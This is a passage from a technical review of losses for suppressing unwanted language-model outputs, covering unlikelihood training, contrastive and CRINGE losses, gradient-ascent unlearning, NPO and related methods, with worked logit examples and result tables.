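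The training helped somewhat with logical inference too. On a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on pairs containing negation rose from 65.5% to 74.5%, but on two larger tests it rose by less than two points. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) beat these results by training BERT further on predicting whether one sentence comes after another.

### Stronger correction for confident answers

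Current models still make the Havana mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the answer did change, it was nearly always still the right kind of thing, such as another city.

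The more confident the models were in an answer such as Madrid, the more often they repeated it when they should have excluded it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to two effects of the word "not" inside the models, which weakens the retrieval of the original answer and promotes a default answer of the same kind. If the weakening is too slight, or if the default is the original answer, the model repeats itself. The causal evidence is incomplete, since strengthening both effects in one model left 58% of the repeated answers unchanged.

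Their loss, called ALiT, asks for a larger correction when the original answer is more confident. It starts from the logits that a frozen copy of the model gives to the first token of the answer, with and without the negation, and extends the difference between them:

target logit = original logit + β × (negated logit − original logit)

When β is 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question. ALiT uses the smallest β, up to 20, that puts some other token as far ahead of the original answer as that answer was ahead of the second-ranked token.

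In the running example, Paris has a logit of 4.50 and Lyon 1.61, a lead of 2.89. If "not" lowers Paris to 3.50, raises Lyon to 2.11 and leaves the other tokens alone, Paris still has the higher logit. To give Lyon a lead of 2.89, β has to be about 3.85, which puts Paris at 0.65 and Lyon at 3.54. The target probabilities are then 0.83 for Lyon and 0.05 for Paris. If Paris had started with a lead of only 1.00 and "not" had shifted the logits by the same amounts, a β of 1.33 would have been enough to give Lyon a lead of 1.00.

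Training then moves the model's probabilities on the negated question towards this target, while a retain loss keeps its answers to ordinary questions steady. The target comes from changes the model already makes in response to "not", so nobody has to write an alternative answer. Unlike the unlikelihood loss, the target specifies where the removed probability should go.

Yoon and colleagues compared ALiT with three older methods on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same retain loss for all four. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

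| Training | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Changed and of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 58.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| DPO | 100% | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| Likelihood loss on a given alternative | 96.8% | 100% | 96.8% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 96.4% |

The unlikelihood loss removed the original answer almost every time, even at a weight of only 0.01. But the trained model gave a suitable wrong answer slightly less often than the untrained one. On free logits the loss would favour other cities, but in this model nearly half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. The study counts empty replies, non-answers and answers of a different type together, so it is unclear how many were gibberish. On five other question sets that the training had not covered, the unlikelihood model scored 52%, the untrained model 45% and ALiT 83%.

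Training on a given alternative did as well as ALiT in the table, but the model came to rely on a few stock answers. Among questions of the same type, the most common answer made up about 92% of replies on average, compared with 13% for ALiT. When the stock answer was also the correct one, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training. ALiT raised this to 40.2%, which still leaves most of these cases wrong.

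These differences barely showed up in general tests. Across four benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and instruction following, the untrained model averaged 78.0%, the unlikelihood model 77.95% and ALiT 77.7%.

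## 2022 to 2023: first measurements of side effects, and losses that name a replacement

From 2019 to 2021, researchers judged the side effects of unlikelihood training mainly by perplexity. In 2022 and 2023, researchers looked more closely at the text that trained models wrote and at how well those models did other tasks. They found that some runs produced gibberish and others made the model less capable. Two groups also designed losses that pair each penalised token with a replacement. All of this work used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, so the error rates are mostly of historical interest, but the arithmetic of the losses applies to models of any size.

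### Penalised tokens can push each other up

In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues sort the vocabulary at each position into the true next token, the penalised tokens and the rest, which they call irrelevant. The token-level unlikelihood penalty raises the logits of irrelevant tokens, as in the worked step that penalises Paris. They add that penalties on several tokens interfere with one another.

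Each penalty raises the logit of every token except its own, and that includes the other penalised tokens. When the loss penalises several tokens at once, the gradient for one of them, token i, is:

p_i × (1 − sum of p_j ÷ (1 − p_j) over the other penalised tokens j)

The fraction p_j ÷ (1 − p_j) is the odds of token j. If the odds of the other penalised tokens add up to more than 1, the bracket is negative and training raises the logit of token i.

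Suppose a developer penalises both Paris and Lyon as unwanted answers. Paris has a probability of 0.90, so its odds are 9 and the gradient for Lyon's logit is 0.05 × (1 − 9), or −0.40. A step of size 1 raises Lyon's logit by 0.40 and its probability from 0.05 to 0.14. The logit of London, an unpenalised answer, rises by only 0.27. The penalties lower Lyon's logit only once the probability of Paris falls below 0.5.

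When the logits are free parameters, this is only a delay, since the probability of Paris keeps falling and the loss eventually lowers Lyon too. The effect matters more in the original use of the loss, where the penalised set contains every earlier word of a passage and one of them is often much more probable than the rest.

The complaint about irrelevant tokens applies to training against repetition, where the correct next token is known and no other token should become more likely. When the goal is a wrong answer, it helps if a wrong token such as "London" becomes more likely.

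### Comparing with the true next token

Jiang and colleagues replaced the penalty with a comparison, which they call the contrastive token loss:

loss = ln(1 + sum of exp(logit of c − logit of the true next token) over every negative example c)

This loss is added to the likelihood loss. Its formula includes only the true token and the negative examples, so it raises the true token's logit, lowers those of the negative examples, and leaves all other logits alone. Negative examples can no longer push each other up, and the loss approaches zero when the true token's logit is far above all of theirs.

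They also took negative examples from only the last 60 tokens instead of the whole preceding passage, and applied the new loss only to the first 150 positions of each 512-token training passage. They fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of four-token runs that were repeats under greedy decoding, and the perplexity on long and short passages.

| Training | Repeats | Perplexity, 512 tokens | Perplexity, 50 tokens |
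|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 50.9% | 18.01 | 25.95 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 33.9% | 18.93 | 26.63 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level unlikelihood | 14.4% | 18.88 | 27.41 |
| Contrastive token loss | 0.8% | 18.72 | 64.01 |
| Human text | 1.1% | – | – |

Jiang and colleagues describe the rise in perplexity, 0.71 points on long passages, as minor, but on short passages it more than doubled. This is probably because the positions where the new loss acted cover all of a 50-token passage but less than half of a 512-token one. Human writers also reuse words often. About 30% of the words in a 100-token stretch of the articles had already occurred in that stretch, and a model that has learned to avoid recent words will give these ordinary repeats too little probability.

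Crowdworkers' judgments of the contrastive model and the model with sequence-level unlikelihood did not differ significantly. Over 100 openings, they preferred the contrastive model's text 48% of the time and the unlikelihood model's 43%, but favored the unlikelihood model on coherence by 45% to 39%. The comparison left out highly repetitive continuations, so it compares the models only when repetition is not an issue. Against human text, the contrastive model lost by 67% to 27%.

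### Gibberish with a good repetition score

Sequence-level unlikelihood had a worse problem. At the learning rate that Jiang and colleagues used for the other methods, its continuations began in normal English and then turned into nonsense. A description of a fish ended in "chin chin chin chin", and one of a lobster included "white bedt sun bedt diligenter". Dividing the learning rate by ten removed the problem but increased repetition. The contrastive loss gave readable text even at a rate ten times higher than the one at which unlikelihood failed.

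The repetition score did not reflect the damage. Only 22% of the words in the lobster passage were repeats, a smaller share than in human text, because the nonsense was varied.

To find out what had gone wrong, Jiang and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over ten continuations. Towards the end of a continuation, the unlikelihood model gave every token a low probability, and the token it chose was only slightly more likely than the others. They attribute this to the one-sided penalty. Repeats are more common late in a continuation, so more penalties fall there, and the sequence-level loss doesn't specify which token should become more likely instead.

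The new loss used a different formula and a different set of negative examples from unlikelihood, so either could have caused the drop in repetition. One comparison suggests it was the formula, because another loss that drew its negative examples from a window of recent tokens, but scored each token separately, still left repeats at 31.8%.

### A replacement from the model itself

The contrastive token loss works only if the correct next token is known. An insult in a chat log has no correct version to compare it with. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, solved this by taking the replacement from the model's own predictions. For each token of a bad reply, training goes through these steps:

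1. Compute the logits at that position, given the prompt and the earlier words of the bad reply.
2. Set the bad token aside and keep the k most probable others. In the experiments k was 5.
3. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities.
4. Apply the loss ln(1 + exp(logit of the bad token − logit of the drawn token)).

Good replies get the ordinary likelihood loss, and a weight α sets the strength of the part that handles bad ones.

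With Paris as the bad token and k at 2, the candidates are Lyon and London, and the draw picks Lyon five times in eight. Paris is 18 times as probable as Lyon, so the loss is ln 19, or 2.94. The push is the bad token's share of the pair's joint probability, here 18/19. A step of size 1 therefore lowers Paris's logit by 0.95 and raises Lyon's by the same amount:

| | Paris | Lyon | London | the | of |
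|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

This is almost the same result as one step of ordinary training on "Lyon", but no one had to write "Lyon" into the data. The logits of London and the function words have not changed, but their probabilities rise a little because the combined probability of Paris and Lyon has fallen.

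The choice of k matters because if k were 4, the draw would pick "the" or "of" one time in five, and the loss would raise that function word's probability just as strongly. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the model is good enough to offer reasonable candidates. The method also treats every word of a bad reply as bad, the same problem He and Glass had with "you" and "are". Each draw follows the words of the original bad reply, so the drawn tokens never have to fit together as a sentence.

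After this training, the model writes new replies to the training prompts. A classifier labels them good or bad, and a second round of training includes them.

### Three tests of the CRINGE loss

Adolphs and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, a 400-million-parameter chatbot had to respond to abusive comments without being abusive itself. In the second, the same chatbot had to avoid contradicting the conversation so far. The third test used a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot with access to a search engine, and about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of the model's replies as good or bad. The last column of the table gives the word overlap (F1 score) between the larger chatbot's replies and those that people wrote.

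| Training | Safe replies | Replies without contradiction | Overlap with human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

The safety figures overstate the benefit of the second round of CRINGE, because the classifier that scored the replies had also labelled the new training data. A separate safety tool scored unlikelihood at 93.8%, one round of CRINGE at 97.5% and two rounds at 99.9%. The order is the same, but the gap between unlikelihood and two rounds of CRINGE shrinks from 13 points to 6.

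Neither loss visibly harmed ordinary small talk. In the safety test, overlap with human replies in small talk was 15.9 for the baseline, 16.5 for unlikelihood and 16.6 for two rounds of CRINGE. However, nobody measured whether the safe replies to abusive comments made sense. Adolphs and colleagues print three of these replies, and all three begin with "I'm sorry". One continues with "Do you have any pets? I have a cat", which is fluent and harmless but has little to do with the prompt.

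In the third test, the second round improved results on topics from the training data but worsened them on new topics, where overlap fell from 18.4 to 17.8 and perplexity rose from 9.6 to 11.6. On the same new topics, the unlikelihood model had an overlap of 18.5 and a perplexity of 9.0. Adolphs and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause of the decline. On this evidence, the newer loss suppresses bad replies better, but its advantage in general conversation is small and does not extend to new topics.

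A year later, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) extended the CRINGE loss to pairs of better and worse replies (*Some things are more CRINGE than others*). They report that the extended version beat DPO on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, and that repeated rounds of training were important for the result.

### Penalties from the start of training

Most experiments with negative examples begin with a trained model. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, instead trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. Automatic scorers rated every sentence for toxicity or personal information, and every line of Python code for breaches of the official style guide. Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary training with five ways of using these ratings:

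- Filtering drops documents with poor average ratings.
- Conditional training puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence and then applies the likelihood loss to everything. In use, the model starts from the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training penalises every token of a poorly rated sentence and uses the likelihood loss on the rest.
- Reward-weighted regression gives better-rated sentences more weight in the likelihood loss.
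- Advantage-weighted regression does the same, but first subtracts the model's own estimate of the rating.

Only unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of bad text. In conditional training, the model still learns the bad text, but as text that follows a "bad" marker. It learns what to write instead from the sentences that follow a "good" marker.

Conditional training gave the best trade-off between reducing bad content and keeping general ability. It cut the average toxicity score of the model's samples from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and it was the only method that no other method beat on both measures in any of the three tasks. Korbak and colleagues measured ability by the distance between a model's probabilities and those of GPT-3 or, for code, those of a related model. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that the comparison with filtering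 is uneven, because filtering used scores for whole documents and conditional training used scores for single sentences. Unlikelihood training also used sentence scores, so its comparison with conditional training does not have this problem.

Unlikelihood greatly reduced toxicity but had only a slight effect on personal information and code style. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model spend ten rounds inventing prompts to provoke bad output. The most effective prompts against each model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the model trained with conditional training, and 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. But the unlikelihood model was the easiest of all to provoke into producing personal information.

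The next table shows average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further training on each test. A model with no pretraining scored 53.4.

| Pretraining | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
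| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Unlikelihood training lowered the toxicity model's score by 3.3 points. Two of its largest drops, about seven points each, were on judging the sentiment of a sentence and rating how similar two sentences are. The personal-information model's score did not drop. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the toxicity model's accuracy was very low, while the personal-information model's was normal. On HumanEval, a test of writing working Python functions, the unlikelihood model scored lowest.

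Broken output could in principle explain the strong result on toxicity, because a model that writes nonsense would be hard to provoke into insults. Korbak and colleagues found slightly more degeneration with unlikelihood than with ordinary training, but none they considered significant. However, they measured degeneration by the share of distinct words within a sample, which would miss varied nonsense like the lobster passage. The low LAMBADA score is a reason to take the broken-output explanation seriously.

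### A different loss under the same name

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report the most striking broken output of the period in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. It comes from a baseline they call unlikelihood. They cite the 2019 work, but their formula instead raises ln P(preferred reply) and lowers ln P(rejected reply), with an optional weight on the second term. Lowering ln P is gradient ascent, whose push does not fade as the rejected text becomes less likely.

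In a test on writing positive film reviews with a large GPT-2 model, Rafailov and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 to 1. DPO earned higher rewards than this baseline for the same amount of drift from the original model. They left the baseline out of their tests on summaries and dialogue because it gave "generally meaningless responses", which they attributed to minimising likelihood without constraint. The appendix includes two of its summaries of Reddit posts, both made up almost entirely of the word "when". Rafailov and colleagues do not report how often this happened or which weight produced the samples.

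DPO scales each update by how wrongly the model ranks the two replies, so updates shrink when the ranking is right. In the main text, Rafailov and colleagues also report that a version without this scaling can cause the model to degenerate.

The baseline's failure is therefore evidence about gradient ascent, not about −ln(1 − p). It also shows that supplying a replacement is not enough to prevent collapse, since the model collapsed even though every update raised the probability of a summary that people had preferred.

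### Formula, strength, negative examples or task

The rise in other tokens comes from the unlikelihood formula itself. The gibberish also depended on training strength, since a learning rate ten times lower prevented it. Adolphs and colleagues tried several learning rates for their unlikelihood baseline while also training it on good replies. In their third test, it had the lowest perplexity of any method for which they report one, 9.1 compared with 10.0 for the original chatbot. So the 2019 loss, if well tuned, need not damage a model's language.

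Lowering the weight on the penalty is a less dependable way to prevent the damage. Korbak and colleagues trained their Python models with a weight of only 0.01, and the models still did worst on HumanEval. Yoon and colleagues later used the same weight in their work on negated questions, and it did not prevent the damage either.

The choice of negative examples may explain part of the damage to the toxicity models. Korbak and colleagues list a threshold that appears to count a sentence as bad if the classifier gave it more than about a 0.0008 chance of being toxic. At that level, many of the penalised sentences were probably harmless. Penalising them would make it harder to elicit toxic text from a model, but would also reduce its ordinary vocabulary.

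The toxicity and personal-information models both used a weight of 1, so the weight cannot explain the difference between their GLUE scores of 68.8 and 72.9. The models differed in subject matter, scorer and threshold, and the results do not show which of these was responsible. Of the harms from the 2019 loss, only the gibberish was tested by changing a single setting.

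## 2022 to 2026: gradient ascent, collapse and bounded losses

People request unlearning when they want a particular text, such as a home address or a chapter of a novel, removed from a model that has already learned it. Retraining the model without that text would remove it exactly, but is far too expensive to repeat for every request. From 2022, researchers instead tried to reverse the training with gradient ascent, which He and Glass had applied to hostile replies three years earlier. This often ruined the model, and researchers have since designed a series of losses intended to make it forget as much with less damage.

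### The likelihood loss in reverse

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to make a model forget private text in a few updates. Training had lowered the likelihood loss on that text, so they raised it again. One of their examples of the privacy risk is Iruda, a chatbot that led to a privacy lawsuit in 2021 after it gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers.

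They tested this on three GPT-Neo models and 200-token passages that the models could largely recite. Each run trained a model against 32 passages and stopped when the model predicted and reproduced them no better than text it had never seen. The table gives averages over five sets of passages, before and after this training.

| Model size | Tokens of the passages predicted correctly | Accuracy on nine classification tests | Word overlap with human dialogue |
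|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 77.4% → 27.4% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.2% → 30.4% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 93.4% → 31.0% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

Unlearning the passages did little damage to the largest model but left the smallest almost unable to hold a conversation. Some runs improved a model. In the best case, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word prediction test, rose from 57.4% to 67.5%.

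The damage also depended on the amount and kind of text. Training the models to forget 128 passages at once substantially damaged all three, but forgetting the same passages in four successive batches of 32 did almost no harm. Ten rounds of ascent on eight passages lowered the middle model's average test accuracy by 0.4 points when the passages were company emails and by 4.5 points when they came from patents.

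Yoon, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Ascent Post-training Enhances Language Model Generalization*, followed up the surprising gains. They ran up to 15 steps of ascent on one random passage in OPT models of 350 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and repeated this with 300 passages per model. On four dialogue tests, the best runs raised the largest model's overlap with human replies from 13.8 to 14.7, slightly above the 14.5 of an unmodified model with 6.7 billion parameters. Raters found the 2.7-billion-parameter model's replies more coherent after ascent than before in 43% of 100 conversations and less coherent in 17%.

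Yoon and colleagues do not explain the effect. The replies became longer and more varied, so a little gradient ascent may have weakened a tendency to repeat stock phrases. They also used examples from the same tasks to pick the best step of each run, which improved the results. On eight classification tests, the typical run made the smallest and largest models worse. In early trials, more than 15 steps mostly did harm.

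### Why ascent does not stop

Ascent lowers the target token's logit by 1 − p, so the reduction is largest when the token's probability is already near zero. It also raises the logit of every other token j by p_j. Once Paris is down to 0.01, there is little left to remove, but further steps still change the other probabilities. Suppose the other four tokens have kept their old proportions, so that Lyon has 0.495. The next step lowers Paris to 0.003, raises Lyon to 0.57 and cuts "the" from 0.10 to 0.08. The last two changes are unintended, and they happen because the most likely alternative gets the largest logit increase.

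Gradient ascent also has no endpoint, because it minimises ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the unwanted answer, and ln p has no lowest value. It is −4.6 when p is 0.01 and −13.8 when p is one in a million. In a real model, each of these full-strength updates changes weights that also produce grammar and unrelated facts.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) named the damage from gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by ascent alone, its general ability soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. The model briefly became more like one retrained without the data to be forgotten, but that resemblance then collapsed too. Stopping early can avoid this, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

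Gradient ascent also doesn't retrace the original training in reverse. The model learned the unwanted text alongside much other text, when its weights were different, whereas ascent starts from the finished model and uses only the unwanted text. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, that ascent follows a new path and leaves the model's internal representations of the text largely intact.

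### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which they derived from DPO. For each reply in a DPO pair, let r be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen reference model. The DPO loss is:

−(1/β) × ln σ(β ln r of the preferred reply − β ln r of the rejected reply)

Here σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive setting. In unlearning, the text to forget can serve as the rejected reply, but there is no preferred one. Zhang and colleagues therefore delete the preferred term and double the constant in front:

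NPO loss = −(2/β) × ln σ(−β ln r) = (2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

The second form follows because σ(−β ln r) equals 1 ÷ (1 + r^β). As the unwanted reply becomes less likely, r^β approaches zero and so does the loss, which means that it has a floor. Differentiating gives the gradient of ln p, which is the ascent gradient, multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so r is 1 and the weight is exactly 1. The first step of NPO is thus the same as a step of ascent. The weight then falls at a speed that depends on β:

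| r | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 | 0.0000000002 |

For the last row, r^0.1 is 0.1, so the weight is 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.18. Because r is the ratio for the whole reply, a 20-token reply reaches 10⁻¹⁰ when each token's probability has dropped from 0.90 to about 0.28. The model might still give much of the reply at that point, but with β at 1, NPO would have practically stopped. With β at 0.1, NPO would still push at nearly a fifth of the strength of gradient ascent.

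As β approaches zero, r^β approaches 1 for any fixed r, so the weight also approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Raising β therefore moves NPO from a loss that doesn't stop pushing the model away from an answer towards one that may stop too early.

Zhang and colleagues also prove how much the weight slows the drift in a simple two-class logistic classifier whose forgotten examples have little in common. The change in its logits on those examples grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO. As a rough illustration, if each step lowered the log-probability of the unwanted reply by exactly that step's weight, 1,000 steps would lower it by 1,000 under ascent and by about 53 under NPO with β at 0.1. NPO also keeps lowering the log-probability for as long as training continues, but the slower pace gives the developer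 far more time to end training.

### Forgetting invented authors

The main test was TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because these authors appear nowhere else, researchers can fine-tune one model on all of them and another on only those it should keep. Unlearning aims to make the first model behave like the second. The standard tasks are to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

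TOFU's two main scores are model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines nine measures of how well the model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the trained model's truth ratios on the questions to be forgotten with those of the retrained model. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, but this only means the test found no clear difference, and differences are hard to detect in the 1% task because it has 40 questions.

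On the 1% task, several methods passed. At 5%, only versions of NPO did, and at 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility. Gradient ascent's forget quality on the 1% task peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply, while that of the NPO versions levelled off.

Zhang and colleagues then enlarged the forget set. NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass when the forget set was 20% or 30% of the data. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001, but it passed once they raised the weight on the retain loss to 5. At 90%, it passed with a weight of 12. Utility was above 0.55 with both of these higher weights. These comparisons use the retrained model to find the best point in training, which a developer with a real deletion request could not do.

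The text also became more readable with NPO. Models trained by ascent tended to repeat words or write nonsense, and models trained to answer "I don't know" sometimes gave that reply to common-sense questions. Models trained with NPO and a retain loss gave wrong answers in the same sentence patterns as the right ones, and still answered other questions fluently. Zhang and colleagues support this comparison with sample answers but give no count of how often each kind occurred.

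### What retain and KL terms can do

A KL term serves a similar purpose to a retain loss. It penalizes differences between the model's probabilities on the retained text and the original model's. The retain loss depends only on the probability of the true next token, while the KL term also keeps the probabilities of the other tokens close to their original values.

Adding a retain loss to NPO improved forgetting as well as utility. On the 10% task, forget quality rose as the weight of the retain loss increased from 0 to 2, then fell as it increased from 2 to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts, so the result resembles a model never trained on facts about the author.

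Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent, a combination known as gradient difference, helps less. On the 5% and 10% tasks, its forget quality peaked below 0.05 and then collapsed. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, give an exact account of the problem for linear regression, where training minimises the retain loss minus ρ times the loss on the forgotten data. With a single forgotten example, the prediction for that example ends up this far from the retrained model's:

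gap = e × ρk ÷ (1 − ρk)

Here e is the retrained model's error on the example, and k is the example's leverage, which is high when the retained data do little to determine the prediction. If k is 0.5, the gap equals e at ρ = 1 and 19 times e at ρ = 1.9, and at ρ = 2 there is no minimum and training diverges. The gap is zero only when ρ is zero, which means training on the retained data with no ascent.

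A language model is very different from linear regression, but the formula shows why the weights are so hard to set. A retain term can restrain ascent only while ρ is below a threshold that depends on the data, and the damage grows steeply as ρ approaches that threshold. In the corresponding formula for NPO, ρ is multiplied by a weight that shrinks as unlearning succeeds, so the product moves further below the threshold.

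### Choosing what takes the answer's place

NPO makes ascent weaker but still leaves the replacement open. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, chose a loss that compares the unwanted token with the most probable other token:

inverted hinge loss = 1 + p(unwanted token) − p(runner-up)

It always lies between 0 and 2. Writing p for the probability of the unwanted token and q for that of the runner-up, one step changes the logits as follows:

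unwanted token: falls by p(1 − p + q)

runner-up: rises by q(1 + p − q)

any other token j: rises by p_j(p − q)

When Paris has probability 0.90 and Lyon 0.05, Paris's logit falls by 0.135, Lyon's rises by 0.093 and London's rises by 0.026. Once Lyon becomes more likely than Paris, p − q is negative, so the logits of London and the function words start to fall. The loss therefore concentrates probability on one replacement, and it lowers Paris's logit by less as Paris's probability approaches zero. It resembles the CRINGE loss, which draws the replacement at random from the top few candidates. Neither loss ensures that the chosen tokens make sense together.

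The next table compares it with gradient ascent in the experiment Jang and colleagues designed. Perplexity is measured on general text, and the retained text comes from Wikipedia.

| Training | Perplexity, 125 million | Perplexity, 1.3 billion | Perplexity, 2.7 billion | Dialogue overlap, 125 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Ascent | 577.8 | 15.8 | 17.9 | 2.6 |
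| Ascent and retain loss | 54.2 | 10.8 | 17.9 | 5.9 |
| Inverted hinge and retain loss | 18.1 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

The inverted hinge loss kept perplexity close to normal at every model size, though gradient ascent with a retain loss did just as well on the middle model. The classification tests had revealed little of the damage to the smallest model, whose accuracy dropped by only 3.5 points while its perplexity rose more than thirtyfold, to 577.8.

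When Cha and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power, the inverted hinge loss pushed too weakly to make the middle model forget within 20 passes over the data. They solved this by starting the added weights from the parts of the model that mattered most for the text to be forgotten.

Label-smoothed ascent keeps the full push and adds something to learn. For each forgotten text, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, pick K − 1 harmless ones, such as similar questions and answers about authors the model should keep, or a refusal if none is close enough. A smoothing rate r, unrelated to the ratio in NPO, sets the weights:

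forgotten text: −(1 − r(K − 1)/K)

each harmless text: −r/K

A negative weight means gradient ascent, and a positive weight means ordinary training. At r = 0 the method is plain ascent. With K = 2 and r = −0.4, the text to be forgotten has a weight of −1.2 and the harmless text has a weight of +0.2, so the model learns the harmless text while the ascent gets slightly stronger. The method smooths across whole texts, and the loss on the text to be forgotten still has no lower bound.

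On the 1% TOFU task, negative rates raised forget quality from 0.05 to as much as 0.40 on an OPT model and from 0.05 to 0.10 on a Phi model. On Llama 2, no rate scored higher than plain ascent, which reached 0.007. Pang and colleagues claim the best forget quality on all three models, but on Llama 2 their method tied with plain ascent and two other methods. The task was also too mild to test for collapse, since plain ascent lowered Llama 2's utility only from 0.62 to 0.60.

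Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, dropped the explicit penalty altogether. Their method, partial model collapse, repeats these steps for every question in the forget set:

1. Draw several answers from the current model.
2. Score each one by how little it overlaps with the answer the model gave before unlearning.
3. Pick one at random, with better chances for higher scores.
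4. Train on it with the ordinary likelihood loss, alongside a retain loss.

If the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.90, ten samples will include some other answer about two times in three. Training on that answer makes it more common in the next round, so the original answer gradually disappears. Scholten and colleagues prove that the average score converges to the maximum if the model starts with some chance of giving a top-scoring answer and training is free of error.

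The score measures only how much an answer differs from the old one, and the trained models often ended up producing invented facts, generic refusals or gibberish. Scholten and colleagues note that a developer could change the score to reward refusals or penalize nonsense.

The table below compares the losses on free logits, where the retain text does not affect the forgotten answer. The third column gives the downward push on Paris's logit after its probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.01, with the other tokens' probabilities in the same proportions to one another as before.

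| Loss on the unwanted answer | Bounded below? | Push at p = 0.01 | Push as p approaches 0 | Replacement named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | Yes | 0.01 | Fades in proportion to p | No |
| Gradient ascent, with or without a retain term | No | 0.99 | Approaches 1 | No |
| Label-smoothed ascent (K = 2, r = −0.4) | No | 1.19 | Approaches 1.2 | Related answers or a refusal |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | Yes | 0.77 | Fades slowly, as p^0.1 | No |
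| NPO, β = 1 | Yes | 0.02 | Fades in proportion to p | No |
| Inverted hinge | Yes | 0.01 | Fades in proportion to p | The runner-up token |
| Likelihood loss on another sampled answer | Yes | 0.01 | Fades in proportion to p | The sampled answer |

At β = 0.1, NPO is much closer to gradient ascent than to the unlikelihood loss until the answer is very improbable. At β = 1, it acts almost like the unlikelihood loss at twice the strength.

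### Where NPO stands now

NPO remains a standard baseline, but later comparisons are less favourable to it than the 2024 results. Scholten and colleagues tested each method with 100 combinations of settings on the 10% TOFU task. Their own method, partial model collapse, achieved a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than NPO, ascent and the other methods on a Phi model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. However, they measured forgetting and utility by word overlap, which does not distinguish a sensible wrong answer from gibberish, and partial model collapse trains the model directly on a score of that kind.

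They also found two side effects of NPO. In unrelated Wikipedia passages, it lowered the probability of words that also occur in the forget set by 0.12 on average, compared with a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. Some words went from nearly certain to nearly impossible. He and Glass had noticed the same damage to ordinary words in 2019. NPO also leaked the answers it was meant to remove. On multiple-choice questions about the forgotten authors, the model often assigned the lowest probability to the correct option, so anyone who knew about the training could use that to find the answer.

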